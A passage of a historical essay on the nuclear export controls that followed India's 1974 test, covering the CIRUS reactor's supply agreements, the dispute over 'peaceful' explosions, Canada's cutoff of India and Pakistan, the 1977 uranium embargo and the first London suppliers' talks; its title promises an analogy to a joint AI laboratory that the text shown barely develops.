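# How nuclear suppliers tightened export rules after India's 1974 test, and what a joint AI laboratory could settle in advance

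## What India was supplied and what it had promised

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device beneath the Thar Desert in Rajasthan. The government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion, meaning one that could serve civil engineering, such as digging a canal or reservoir. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay (now Mumbai). Canada had provided the reactor as development aid, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. India had promised both countries to use what they sent only for peaceful purposes.

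Over the next four years, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, seven exporting countries agreed on common guidelines in London, and the US Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. These measures came too late for CIRUS, which had already been making plutonium for a decade. Partners planning to build AI models in a joint laboratory face the same problem, but they can still settle their terms before anyone takes a copy of the models home.

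In this history, diversion means using material, equipment or knowledge supplied for peaceful purposes to make a weapon or other nuclear explosive. Safeguards are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna carries out most of them.

### How CIRUS made plutonium

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Inside a reactor, uranium-235 atoms split and give off heat and neutrons. Some of those neutrons split more uranium-235 and keep the reaction going. Others are absorbed by uranium-238, which turns within days into plutonium-239, which can fuel a bomb. Every reactor that runs on uranium makes some plutonium this way.

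CIRUS was quite good at producing plutonium for weapons. It ran on natural uranium, which needs a moderator, such as heavy water, that slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them. Its operators could also take the fuel out early, before much plutonium-240 built up, an isotope that makes a weapon harder to design. CIRUS was a near-copy of NRX, a research reactor at Chalk River in Ontario, and it generated no electricity. Some archive summaries mistakenly call it a CANDU, the Canadian type of power reactor.

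Plutonium in used fuel is of little use to a bomb-maker because it makes up only about one part in a thousand of the metal and the rods are intensely radioactive. A reprocessing plant dissolves the rods in acid and chemically separates the plutonium, which can then be used in a weapon. Canadian officials understood this early. Wershof (1958), Canada's envoy to the IAEA, gave his American counterpart there a paper setting out his government's view that enrichment plants were too expensive for most countries and too large to hide, but that a chemical processing plant was much cheaper and might be built and run in secret. Canada did not sell India reprocessing technology, so no single supplier controlled the whole chain from uranium to bomb. Ralph Lysyshyn, a Canadian foreign ministry official, later told parliamentarians that India had obtained the technology elsewhere (Standing Committee on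 Foreign Affairs and International Trade, *Evidence*, 1998).

The output of the reactor follows from its heat. Splitting about one gram of uranium-235 gives one megawatt-day of heat, and in lightly used natural uranium the same megawatt-day leaves behind about 0.9 grams of plutonium. For a 40-megawatt reactor that runs 70 per cent of the time:

40 MW × 365 days × 0.70 × 0.9 g ≈ 9,200 g, or 9.2 kg of plutonium a year.

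The IAEA measures such amounts against a "significant quantity", which is 8 kg for plutonium. This is roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that a state could make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture.

| Share of time running | Plutonium per year | Days needed for 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.6 kg | 444 |
| 70% | 9.2 kg | 317 |
| 90% | 11.8 kg | 247 |

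Estimates from the period fall inside this range. Wershof's paper put the output of an NRX-type reactor at 9 kg a year and assumed 10 kg for a weapon. Canadian experts cited in Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* thought India could reach 12 kg a year if it wanted to. The most useful figure for the position before the test is in *Possibility of an Indian Nuclear Test* (Cline, 1972), a State Department intelligence paper. It estimated that CIRUS might have made as much as 70 kg since 1963, of which India might already have separated 50 to 60 kg. Seventy kilograms over eight or nine years implies that the reactor ran a little over 60 per cent of the time, which is plausible. The separated stock would have been six or seven significant quantities. These are outsiders' estimates, because no foreign inspector had a right to see the reactor's fuel records.

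### The two supply agreements

Canada and India signed the reactor agreement on 28 April 1956 under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth programme of aid to South and South-East Asia. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), an archive summary of the agreement, India provided the site, the facilities, and local labour and materials. Canada paid the external costs of designing and manufacturing the reactor and supervising its installation, and trained Indian staff. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) says the promise also covered the related fissile material. The commentator in a newsreel of the time, Learning on Screen's *Canada/India Atom Plant*, put the shared cost at £5 million and said India would have "complete control" once the reactor was running.

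The negotiators left open whether the fuel would come from Canada or India. The two governments were to agree on the terms before the reactor was ready to start. This gap later determined how much inspection Canada could obtain.

The United States supplied the heavy water. The Atomic Energy Commission, the US body that then ran both civil and military nuclear work, approved 11 short tons for India on top of 10 already authorised, according to its minutes. The price was $28 a pound, or about $616,000 for the additional 11 tons. The commissioners found the sale to be in the interest of national security. Some American files give 16 March 1956 as the date the two sides signed the contract, and others give 16 March 1960. The earlier date fits better, since the Commission's minutes approving the sale also deal with the budget for the 1956 fiscal year.

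The State Department (1970), in a cable to its New Delhi embassy, quoted the clause at the center of the later dispute. India's government could use the water only in India, in connection with "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes", and could not resell it. The clause did not mention plutonium, although the water's main function was to let a reactor run that would inevitably make some. Sisco (1972), in *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments*, a briefing for a White House review group, included a legal annex that extended the promise to the plutonium from CIRUS and to any later generations of plutonium that India might breed from it. This extension reflected the American view of what India had accepted and does not appear in the clause's wording.

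Neither agreement gave the supplier a right to inspect. Cline's paper concluded that in practice the agreements could not stop India from using CIRUS plutonium in experiments on nuclear explosives, as long as India kept the work secret.

### Why Canada accepted so little inspection

Timing is part of the explanation. As the Pakistani newspaper Dawn correctly notes, IAEA safeguards did not exist when Canada sold the reactor in 1956. But timing does not explain what happened next, because Canada had a worked-out policy by the time it raised safeguards again in the fuel negotiations.

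Wershof's 1958 paper contained that policy. It began from the position that safeguards should follow Canadian uranium abroad through every stage, including reprocessing. It then compared two levels of inspection. A resident staff of inspectors might hold undetected diversion to 2 or 3 per cent of the material, while periodic audits with spot checks by visiting inspectors might miss anything below 5 to 10 per cent. The looser system was not obviously reckless for an NRX-type reactor. Five per cent of 9 kg a year is 0.45 kg, so a cheat would need about twenty years to collect the 10 kg for one weapon. The paper recommended audits and spot checks, mainly because buyers would look for other sources if the rules became onerous. It also warned that a government bent on a weapon would more probably seize its material openly than pilfer it, and that suppliers should refuse a buyer whose good faith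 they seriously doubted.

Less than eighteen months later Canada accepted terms well below its own recommendation. The record is a secret memo of April 1960, the State Department's *Safeguards* (1960), which describes a letter from the Canadian High Commissioner in New Delhi to Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru, dated 6 February 1960. Harry Williamson of the Canadian embassy in Washington let an American official read the letter but would not leave a copy. Its main terms were these:

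- Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements for the reactor.
- India would use the Canadian material, and any plutonium made from it, only for peaceful purposes.
- India's own atomic energy commission would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel elements once a year.
- If Canada asked, India would agree to a joint audit, but the two sides would write the report together.
- The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel.

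The last term was unworkable because Canadian and Indian fuel would sit side by side in the reactor, and the drafters acknowledged in the letter that nobody could tell which plutonium came from which element. (According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States supplied the other half of the first fuel load. The 1960 memo refers to Indian elements, and it deserves more trust because it was written at the time.) Canada had no right to demand the plutonium back. Instead, India could choose to offer Canada an equivalent quantity at a fair market price, and Canada had first option on any plutonium that India did not want to keep.

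The American concluded that the Canadians "had no safeguards". Williamson, speaking off the record, did not defend the deal. Lorne Gray, the president of the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had negotiated it with Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, and Canada's foreign ministry had learned of it only afterwards. By then Canada was so deeply involved in the project that it accepted whatever terms it could get. Williamson believed that his country had made a mistake and would not repeat it.

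Three days later he called again with a fuller defence. He argued that Canada could not add safeguards in a supplement because the 1956 agreement had contained none, and that if Canada had held out, India would have finished the reactor without Canadian advisers and loaded it entirely with Indian fuel. The Canadians feared that the reactor would then fail and damage their reputation. The American replied to the first point that his own government routinely corrected such omissions in the next contract. The second point is harder to dismiss, because Wershof's paper had already listed India among the countries that would rather cut back their programmes or make expensive fuel at home than buy fuel subject to inspection. Canada had committed itself to supplying the reactor in 1956 and had kept back only the fuel, which was the one thing India could replace. Even so, Canada stood to lose mostly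 prestige by refusing.

Ottawa took a firmer line on power stations. In a memorandum to the French foreign ministry, recorded in a diplomatic telegram, *Page 132 from FCO 371_149472* (2023), Canada said it would insist on adequate safeguards if Canadian firms bid to build nuclear power stations in India, and that it wanted the other suppliers to do the same. India later accepted IAEA inspection of the Canadian-designed Rajasthan power reactors but continued to refuse it at CIRUS.

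### What "peaceful purposes" meant

Nobody disputed that India had promised peaceful use. The governments disagreed about whether a nuclear explosion could be one.

India held that whether an explosion broke its commitment depended on the explosion's purpose. Sisco's annex records the position of Indian representatives that an explosive used to build canals or reservoirs would not violate the commitment. The wording gave them some support, and Cline's paper conceded that neither CIRUS agreement specifically ruled out "peaceful" explosions. An interagency study of September 1972, the State Department's *Response to National Security Study Memorandum 156*, traced the ambiguity to a difference between two international texts. The IAEA's founding Statute provides for safeguards against the use of nuclear material to further "any military purpose", while the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of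 Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, refers to "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". India could argue that the NPT's drafters would not have needed to name explosive devices separately if the older phrase had covered them. The NPT also promised its members access to the benefits of peaceful explosions, and the United States had offered to provide them, so Washington accepted that an explosion could have a peaceful purpose. Brazil also contested the American interpretation at the IAEA in 1972.

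The United States answered on 16 November 1970, when American officials gave the Indian Atomic Energy Commission an aide-memoire, an informal diplomatic note. Its text survives in Sisco's briefing. The officials argued that the technology of a peaceful nuclear explosive is indistinguishable from that of a weapon, and that anyone who has such a device can use it to destroy, whatever its maker intends. They concluded that developing one is "tantamount to" developing a nuclear weapon, and that putting CIRUS plutonium into one would not count as peaceful use under the heavy-water contract.

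The central question is whether "peaceful" describes the owner's intention or the object's capability. If it describes intention, the promise depends on the owner's word, which no inspector can check, because an explosive meant for digging a canal is physically the same as one meant for destroying a city. If it describes capability, the state breaks the promise by building an explosive, which can be observed. The American reading is clearly the better rule for preventing the spread of weapons, but it is more open to challenge as a reading of a 1956 contract. The aide-memoire set it out fourteen years after the sale and relied on American obligations under the NPT, a treaty that India had not joined. It also had to stretch a clause about heavy water to cover plutonium.

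Canada took its objections to the top of the Indian government. The National Security Archive's *Canada "Unsettled" by 1968 Discovery that India Might be Developing "Nuclear Device"* dates Canadian unease to 1968 and says India insisted it was free to use the technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosives. Around the autumn of 1970, India stopped publishing plutonium production statistics. According to the documents in the Wilson Center's *U.S. Post-Mortem on 1974 Indian Test Criticized Intelligence Community Performance*, this led Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau, and later other Canadian officials, to warn India directly against using Canadian plutonium in any kind of nuclear device. In 1972, Canada's nuclear regulator judged that India could easily take enough material for a first device and write it off as scrap or processing losses.

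After the test, India maintained that it had broken no agreement. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable sent the same day, the American diplomat Schneider (1974) reviewed the record to see whether Indian officials had been straightforward. He noted that India did not share the American interpretation of the heavy-water contract. He also found "no dissimulation", since Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had said openly a year earlier that India was studying nuclear explosives for peaceful uses. That August, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) took a sterner view. It argued that the aide-memoire had in effect warned India against the course it then took, and that silence would undermine the principle that Washington wanted other buyers to accept. The same paper shows that the Americans still wanted to clarify whether their heavy water had been in use when CIRUS made the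 plutonium for the device.

India had an arguable case on the wording alone. Its case was much weaker if we also consider that both suppliers had told it years in advance how they read the promise. But by 1970 Canada and the United States also knew that India read the central term differently, and they had neither inspectors in the reactor nor any right to remove the plutonium. Sisco's annex identified only one nuclear sanction with much force, withholding fuel from another Indian power station, and even that might lead India to stop repaying American loans.

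### The export rules in force in 1974

By the time of the test, two kinds of nuclear safeguards existed, which Lysyshyn explained to the Standing Committee on Foreign Affairs and International Trade. Under facility-specific safeguards, which the IAEA organised into a system in 1966, inspectors check a named plant or shipment and nothing else in the country. Full-scope safeguards, which the agency developed after 1970 for NPT members without nuclear weapons, cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities, present and future, whoever supplied them. Inspectors do similar daily work under both. They compare records with what they find, measure the material, take samples, and use seals and cameras to make sure nothing moves between visits.

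Only the first kind applied to India. Congressional Digest's *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation* notes that India had refused to join the NPT, which it regarded as discriminatory. The treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. IAEA inspectors could therefore visit Rajasthan and the American-built reactors at Tarapur, but not CIRUS or the power reactors India was building for itself near Madras.

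Article III.2 of the NPT bars members from providing nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply to the material concerned. The rule covers sales to countries outside the treaty, such as India, but it requires safeguards only on the export and the material that passes through it. The rest of the buyer's programme may remain uninspected. The article did not apply to deliveries made before 1970, and it bound only members. France was not a member, although its diplomats said it would behave as if it were. The American study of 1972 nonetheless recorded that France had supplied India with technology for making heavy water for the uninspected Madras reactors.

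Article III.2 also did not specify which goods were "especially designed or prepared". From 1971 a group of exporting states, later known as the Zangger Committee after its Swiss chairman, Claude Zangger, met in Vienna to settle this. They drew up a "trigger list" of items whose export would trigger a demand for safeguards. It covered nuclear material, reactors and their main components, heavy water, reprocessing plants and enrichment equipment. For each sale to a country outside the NPT, the exporter was to obtain IAEA safeguards on the item, the same conditions on any re-export, and an assurance that the buyer would not use the material in nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices".

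Those last words would have settled the argument about canals. Had Canada sold CIRUS on these terms, India would have had to renounce explosions of every kind and admit inspectors to the reactor. But the members published their list only in September 1974, nearly four months after the test. It was also an informal understanding, which each government carried out through its own export licences. France took no part. According to the American study of 1972, the committee would be worth more if the Soviet Union, France and others applied the same standard. The list covered objects, so a supplier could still pass on designs and know-how without triggering its conditions, and a buyer could accept inspectors at an imported reactor while building another without inspection. The members had also not agreed how to respond if a buyer broke its promises, so each supplier had to decide that for itself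 in May 1974.

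## How Canada cut off nuclear cooperation with India

On 22 May 1974, four days after the test, Canada's foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, announced that his government had suspended shipments of nuclear equipment and material to India. It had also told Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) to stop cooperating on Indian reactor projects and exchanging technology with India's atomic energy commission. *Past CANDU Sales* (1996), a history by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, an anti-nuclear campaign group, quotes his statement.

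"Equipment and material" was a broad category. Officials later told the Standing Committee on Foreign Affairs and International Trade that Canadian exporters need a permit and a licence for uranium, heavy water and nuclear technology as well as for reactors. The suspension also applied to deliveries that Ottawa had already approved. *Permit cancelled* (1975), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, reported that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told India's parliament in February 1975 that Canada had cancelled an export permit for nuclear equipment, apparently because of the test. The Statesman, an Indian newspaper, reports that Canada also stopped its other aid to India, except for food, fertiliser and an agreement to roll over debt.

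Trudeau had warned Gandhi in October 1971 that Canada would have to reassess its nuclear cooperation if India used plutonium from CIRUS or the Rajasthan power reactors in an explosive device. She dismissed the concern as "hypothetical", according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility. The warning did not commit Canada to any specific action, and Sharp's announcement was also provisional, suspending cooperation "pending clarification of the situation". A retired professor of international relations writing in The Statesman stresses that Sharp did not terminate cooperation, and that a divided Canadian government still thought it might resume the partnership.

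### The unfinished reactor at Rajasthan

The suspension did the most damage at Rawatbhata in Rajasthan, the site of two 200-megawatt power reactors of Canadian design. Rajasthan 1 had been running since 1972, but Rajasthan 2 was still under construction when the Canadian staff stopped work. Canada had agreed in 1966 to supply the second reactor and had lent $38.5 million for Canadian services and equipment. Rajasthan 2 did not start up until 1981, a delay that the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility attributes to the loss of Canadian support.

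By a rough estimate from the Coalition's dates, India may have lost about six years. Rajasthan 1 took nine years from agreement to operation, and at that pace Rajasthan 2 would have started in 1975. But India finished Rajasthan 2 without Canadian help, 15 years after the agreement. The two reactors it ordered for its own station near Madras took about as long, at 17 and 15 years.

India could finish the reactor because much of what it needed was already in the country. AECL had given it the design information for the 200-megawatt type free of charge. Indian content made up 55 per cent of Rajasthan 1 and 75 per cent of Rajasthan 2, although the second figure may partly reflect the cutoff, since India had to find substitutes for what Canada withheld.

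The suspension had almost no effect on CIRUS, which had already been running for fourteen years. If plutonium makes up about one part in a thousand of the used fuel, producing 9 kg a year takes only about nine tonnes of natural uranium, which India could mine and make into fuel at home. Canada also could not take back the plutonium that India had already separated, which American analysts had estimated at 50 to 60 kg two years before the test.

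A complete break also risked ending international inspectors' access to the Rajasthan station. Some officials of Canada's nuclear regulator, who had inspected the Canadian-assisted sites in India, privately disputed a public statement by AECL's president, Lorne Gray, that the material for the device could not have come from Rajasthan, according to a cable from the U.S. Embassy in Ottawa. They had doubts but had not established that it did. Lysyshyn, the foreign ministry official, said in 1998 that the IAEA was confident that nobody had used the station's spent fuel in an explosive. That confidence depended on inspectors' access, which Canada had good reason to preserve.

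### The terms of December 1974

In June 1974 Sharp asked Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, how to prevent the spread of nuclear technology and what to tell Argentina and Egypt, which also wanted nuclear energy. Kissinger conceded that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to a summary of the *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974). Canada had an immediate interest in the Argentine case because AECL and an Italian partner had signed a contract in December 1973 to build a 600-megawatt reactor at Cordoba.

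The Canadian cabinet approved a new export policy in December 1974. It had eight points, of which the government disclosed three that month and the rest in 1975. The central one was a binding assurance that the buyer would not use Canadian material, equipment or technology in any nuclear explosive device, with no exception for devices that the buyer called peaceful. Another sent nuclear exporters through the trade department and the nuclear regulator. The remaining points, which Lysyshyn listed in 1998 as commitments in Canada's nuclear cooperation agreements, work as follows:

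- **Retransfer.** The buyer needs Canada's consent before it passes Canadian items to a third country.
- **Reprocessing.** The buyer needs consent before it reprocesses Canadian fuel, and Canada also controls how the buyer stores and uses the plutonium afterwards.
- **High enrichment.** The buyer needs consent before it enriches Canadian uranium beyond 20 per cent uranium-235, the conventional threshold above which uranium counts as potential weapons material.
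- **Fallback inspection.** If the IAEA cannot apply safeguards in the country, Canada may carry out its own.
- **Copied equipment.** The terms extend to equipment that the buyer builds from Canadian technology, including copies made by reverse engineering.
- **Physical protection.** The buyer must guard Canadian items against theft and misuse.

By 1998 Canada had 22 such agreements covering 36 countries. Their terms also apply to foreign equipment and nuclear material that a buyer uses with Canadian items. Any fuel put into a Canadian reactor would therefore fall under the agreement, which solves the problem of mixed fuel that the CIRUS negotiators left open in 1960.

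Fallback inspection had a precedent at Rajasthan. When the IAEA took over safeguards there, its agreement with Canada and India suspended, rather than cancelled, the two governments' own rights over the nuclear material for as long as the agency's safeguards applied.

### Two years of talks

Canada now asked India to accept these terms as a condition of renewed cooperation. India offered safeguards only at the two Rajasthan reactors, which was little more than it had agreed to with Canada and the IAEA by 1971.

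The Canadian terms would have required much more of India than that. Under the ban on explosives, India would have given up the right to use anything with a Canadian connection in a nuclear explosion, a right it claimed to have exercised lawfully in May 1974. The rule on copied equipment went further. India was building its Madras reactors on the Rajasthan model, so the rule could have imposed Canadian conditions on a station that India regarded as its own and that had no foreign inspectors. In return, Canada could offer parts, fuel and advice for power stations that India was prepared to finish more slowly by itself.

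Accounts differ on why the talks ended. Lysyshyn writes that Canada terminated cooperation when it became clear that India would not agree to the stronger requirements. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility calls India's limited offer the "nominal" reason. The Statesman puts more weight on Allan MacEachen, Sharp's successor as foreign minister, who, with several cabinet colleagues, ruled out a resumption because they thought India had been duplicitous. These versions are compatible, since India made only a partial offer and ministers who no longer trusted it had little reason to accept.

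Canada formally ended nuclear cooperation with India on 18 May 1976, the second anniversary of the test. This changed little in practice, because Canada had not cooperated with India since 1974, but it removed the prospect of a settlement, the only inducement Canada still had. IAEA inspectors continued to visit both Rajasthan reactors, but not CIRUS.

Mazer (1981), in *The Evolution of Canadian Agreements for Co-Operation in Nuclear Weapons and Technology*, wrote that the Indian test had shown that moral suasion was an inadequate basis for non-proliferation. The talks showed that legal terms had a related weakness, because however well Canada drafted them, they bound India only if it signed, and by 1974 India no longer needed to.

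### Pakistan and the statement of 22 December 1976

Canada had agreed in 1965 to supply Pakistan with a 137-megawatt power reactor near Karachi, known as KANUPP, which had been under an IAEA safeguards agreement since 1969. Pakistan, unlike India, had not exploded a nuclear device, but Canada still asked it to accept the stronger terms.

Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto objected to the comparison with India, saying at a press conference in Ottawa during the talks that he hoped Canada would not equate Pakistan with a country that had betrayed its confidence. "Canada was misled, taken for a ride," he said, according to a report that Dawn reprinted. He also said that Pakistan had no interest in an atomic explosion, but at the same press conference he discussed its agreement to buy a reprocessing plant from France.

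The talks failed, and Canada ended cooperation in December 1976, according to the anti-nuclear researcher David Martin in *Canadian Nuclear Cooperation with India & Pakistan*. A British Foreign Office file on supplier states records that the cutoff covered nuclear exports and technical aid (FCO, 1977). Canada had withdrawn from a reactor under inspection because Pakistan would not accept conditions that were not in the original agreement. To Pakistan, this looked like punishment for India's conduct. Canada could reply that it had shown the same trust when it signed its agreement with India.

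The terms of December 1974 still had a large gap. They applied only to Canadian items and to whatever a buyer made with them or copied from them. A country could meet every condition at a power station supplied by Canada while making plutonium in another reactor that it had built itself or bought from another supplier. Don Jamieson, by then foreign minister, told the House of Commons on 22 December 1976 that a new policy would close this gap. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Canada Regarding Its New Nuclear Export Policy* (1977) reprints his statement in full.

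Under future contracts, Canada would ship reactors and uranium to a state without nuclear weapons only if that state had ratified the NPT or otherwise accepted full-scope safeguards. The one exception was radioisotopes for medicine, farming, industry and other peaceful uses. Jamieson added that Canada would end nuclear shipments to any such state that exploded a nuclear device. Customers would therefore know the penalty before signing, whereas India had heard only that Canada might reassess.

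If this rule had existed in 1956, Canada could not have sold CIRUS to India on the terms it did. When Canada applied the rule in 1976, it did not cover CIRUS or the contracts that Canada had already signed.

### The uranium embargo of 1977

Canada had more influence over customers that still depended on its deliveries. Around the start of 1977, it used that influence on allies by halting uranium shipments to the European Community and Japan until they accepted stronger safeguards. The dispute was mainly over the December 1974 terms, because Jamieson's rule applied only to future contracts.

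The Community imported about 80 per cent of its uranium, according to the European Commission (1977). West Germany relied heavily on Canada. Klein (1976), in *Canada's part in providing the Federal Republic of Germany with nuclear fuels*, calculated that Canadian uranium had met about a quarter of German demand from 1960 to 1975, and that existing contracts would cover 30 per cent of estimated demand up to 1986. A large power reactor of the usual type needs very roughly 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year, over twenty times what CIRUS needed to make 9 kg of plutonium. Germany therefore could not easily replace a lost supplier with a small domestic mine. It also had a deadline for sending the uranium to the Soviet Union for enrichment. By February 1977 West Germany was in difficulties, according to a Reuters report in Press, *Canada, Common Market near nuclear accord* (1977).

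That report expected an agreement soon, but the negotiations took another eleven months. The Community appealed to Canada in February to keep up supplies, and in June the European Community Information Service issued the statement *EC urges Canada to rethink uranium ban* (1977). France was the main obstacle because it accepted neither the NPT nor IAEA safeguards. Canada needed an agreement that covered every Community country, since uranium could move freely between them.

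Canada and Euratom, the Community's nuclear organisation, finally settled by an exchange of letters on 16 January 1978. The Official Journal of the European Communities published the letters as *Amendment to the Agreement of 6 October 1959* (1978). Their terms fell short of Canada's stated policy on several points.

| What Canada required from 1974 | What Euratom accepted in 1978 |
|---|---|
| No use in any nuclear explosive device | Accepted, together with a ban on other military uses |
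| Canadian consent to reprocessing and high enrichment | Advance notice and consultation; Euratom may go ahead in existing and planned plants |
| Canadian inspection if IAEA safeguards lapse | The two sides must agree on another system that follows IAEA principles |
| Terms extend to copied equipment | Terms extend to equipment that the member state itself designates as based on Canadian information |

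Canada made its largest concession on reprocessing, over which it had wanted a veto. The main text of the letters appears to grant one by allowing reprocessing only on conditions that both sides had agreed in writing, but an annex supplied those conditions at once. Euratom had to tell Canada how much material it would process, where, and what it would do with the product. The consultations that followed were not to affect either side's commercial or industrial policy. The annex was an interim arrangement, pending an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. In the meantime, Canada would limit its uranium sales broadly to Europe's current needs, which kept Europe from building up a large stock on the softer terms.

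The clause on copied equipment was also weaker than it looks, because it gave Canada no right to add a reactor to the list if a country built it from Canadian plans and did not declare it. This might matter little with West Germany but would have mattered a great deal with a buyer such as India.

Canada's agreement with Euratom gave it two protections that it had lacked with India. The safeguards terms would last as long as any of the equipment or material existed, even if Euratom ended the agreement. Either party could also take a dispute over a term's meaning to three arbitrators, whose decision would bind both. Canada and India had argued for years over what "peaceful" meant, with nobody to settle it.

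Under the letters, Canadian uranium could go to France for enrichment or reprocessing as long as it left afterwards. None could stay for use in France until a safeguards agreement between France, Euratom and the IAEA came into force.

Japan had a different complaint. It bought Canadian uranium that the United States had enriched, so both governments attached their own conditions to it, and the Japanese said these were difficult and sometimes impossible to reconcile. Canada and the United States signed an interim agreement in November 1977 that eased the problem but did not remove it. According to Press, *Canadian uranium exports to resume* (1977), the agreement cleared the way for new shipments to Japan and Europe. Japan signed its own protocol with Canada on 22 August 1978, and it took effect on 2 September 1980, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *Atomic energy* (1983). Much like the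 Euratom letters, the protocol requires the two sides to agree on a substitute if IAEA inspection lapses, according to the text published by the Japan Atomic Energy Commission.

The embargo supports the view that a supplier has more influence while the customer still needs deliveries. Canada obtained lasting legal commitments from Europe in about a year, whereas two years of talks with India had produced nothing. But the comparison overstates the embargo's effect, because no Community member had to give up a weapons programme to get the uranium. Seven members had no nuclear weapons and already accepted IAEA verification, and Britain and France had built their arsenals without needing this uranium. Canada gave way on reprocessing, where its demand did threaten European plans.

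### The cost and the critics

Jamieson told the Commons that Canada was prepared to "accept the commercial consequences of being clearly ahead of other suppliers" to curb proliferation, but he gave no figure for them. AECL was in financial trouble in these years, but its best-known loss came from the Argentine reactor, not from this policy. By May 1977 it had set aside $130 million for losses on that reactor, after inflation had overtaken a contract that it had priced too low.

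Customers thought Canada was asking too much. The Indian critique in The Statesman is about influence, since a supplier that ends cooperation also loses its chance to persuade. After 1974, Canada turned its foreign aid towards Africa and treated India with what the scholar Ashok Kapur called "benign neglect", while India attached less importance to Canada.

Canadian anti-nuclear groups thought the government was asking too little. *Time to Stop and Think* (1977), by Edwards, president of the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, called for a moratorium on plans for reprocessing. The Coalition later argued that a buyer can ignore a safeguard that exists only on paper, as it believed India had done. Some politicians shared the suspicion. Bob Mills, an opposition member of the Standing Committee on Foreign Affairs and International Trade, told officials in 1998 that if Canada needed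 the money from reactor sales, it should say so, put in the best safeguards it could and stop acting righteous. Lysyshyn replied that the NPT promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that renounced weapons, so a supplier that refused everyone would not be honouring the treaty.

Martin also argued that Canada gave up a powerful sanction in 1989 when it allowed India and Pakistan back into an information exchange among reactor owners on safety grounds. The pressure tubes that hold the fuel in these reactors were becoming brittle, and he believed that without Canadian help India would probably have had to close both Rajasthan reactors and Pakistan would almost certainly have had to close KANUPP. The argument is more convincing for Pakistan, which accepted Canadian safety assistance under IAEA auspices. India turned down a similar offer in 1990, and in 1995 its officials said they would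 replace the tubes alone if necessary, even if it took longer.

Jamieson had identified a more basic limit in 1976. Canada controlled only its own exports, and a buyer that disliked its terms could go to another supplier. He told the Commons that Canada had urged the other exporters to require full-scope safeguards and that they had not agreed. Another British file, FCO (1977), records that Canada went further in London the following April and proposed making the suppliers' common guidelines binding by changing "should" to "shall" throughout.

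## How the suppliers agreed common export rules in London

A supplier that refuses a sale loses the business, and the refusal prevents nothing if the buyer can go elsewhere. Suppose seven countries can build a reprocessing plant, and each would turn down a risky buyer nine times out of ten, whatever the others do. The chance that all seven refuse is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, so the buyer will find a seller slightly more than half the time. If one of the seven is always willing to sell, the buyer can get a plant even if the other six refuse.

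A nuclear exporter that expects a rival to offer easier terms has a reason to ease its own, since the buyer will get the plant anyway. But it loses little by insisting on safeguards if it trusts its competitors to insist on the same ones. Officials who met in London in June 1975 wanted common rules for nuclear trade to avoid unfair competition, according to an archive summary of the British record, *Pages 13-18 from FCO 66754* (2023).

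In March 1974, before India's test, an American interagency committee warned that exporters might ignore the Zangger Committee's list if they thought France would undercut them by selling the same items without safeguards, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). France was a major exporter that had refused to sign the NPT and judged each sale case by case. It had taken the same position in an earlier group of Western suppliers in the 1960s, according to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history drawn largely from British archives.

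### A small meeting outside the treaty

On 3 June 1974, Kissinger approved talks with other suppliers on common principles for exporting enrichment technology, but he had not yet decided what form they should take. In a paper for a meeting on 12 July, his staff called the lack of French cooperation potentially the greatest obstacle to effective export controls. No record of that meeting has surfaced, but a transcript survives of the next one, on 2 August, at which Kissinger decided to go ahead. He told his staff that he was reluctant to see the United States "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote" when proliferation threatened many other countries first. He wanted those countries to share the work, and chose to begin with Moscow and Paris.

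Later that month Winston Lord, the State Department's head of policy planning, and Fred Iklé, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave Kissinger a choice between a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters and a larger, well-publicised conference. He chose the smaller meeting, probably because it would be easier to manage and more likely to reach agreement. It also excluded every country that the rules would affect mainly as a buyer. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany.

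The new group would also have no formal link to the NPT. Charles Van Doren, an American arms control official, told the British that the Zangger Committee's tie to the treaty had made its work unacceptable to France. He thought it might have been wiser to draft the committee's conclusions more broadly.

The Americans set out their proposals in a paper of five points, which they took to Moscow in October 1974 and had sent to all six governments by the end of November. Stewart reproduces them from the British copy:

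- Suppliers would cooperate with states without nuclear weapons only under agreements on peaceful use.
- They would export only under IAEA safeguards, which would also cover nuclear material made with the exports.
- They would show special restraint in supplying weapons-grade material and the means of enrichment or reprocessing.
- Buyers would have to protect materials and plants physically.
- Suppliers might set stringent conditions for sensitive exports to regions where these could add to the risk of conflict.

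The first point excluded "peaceful" nuclear explosives. The restraint in the third point included safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities and multinational ownership of sensitive plants.

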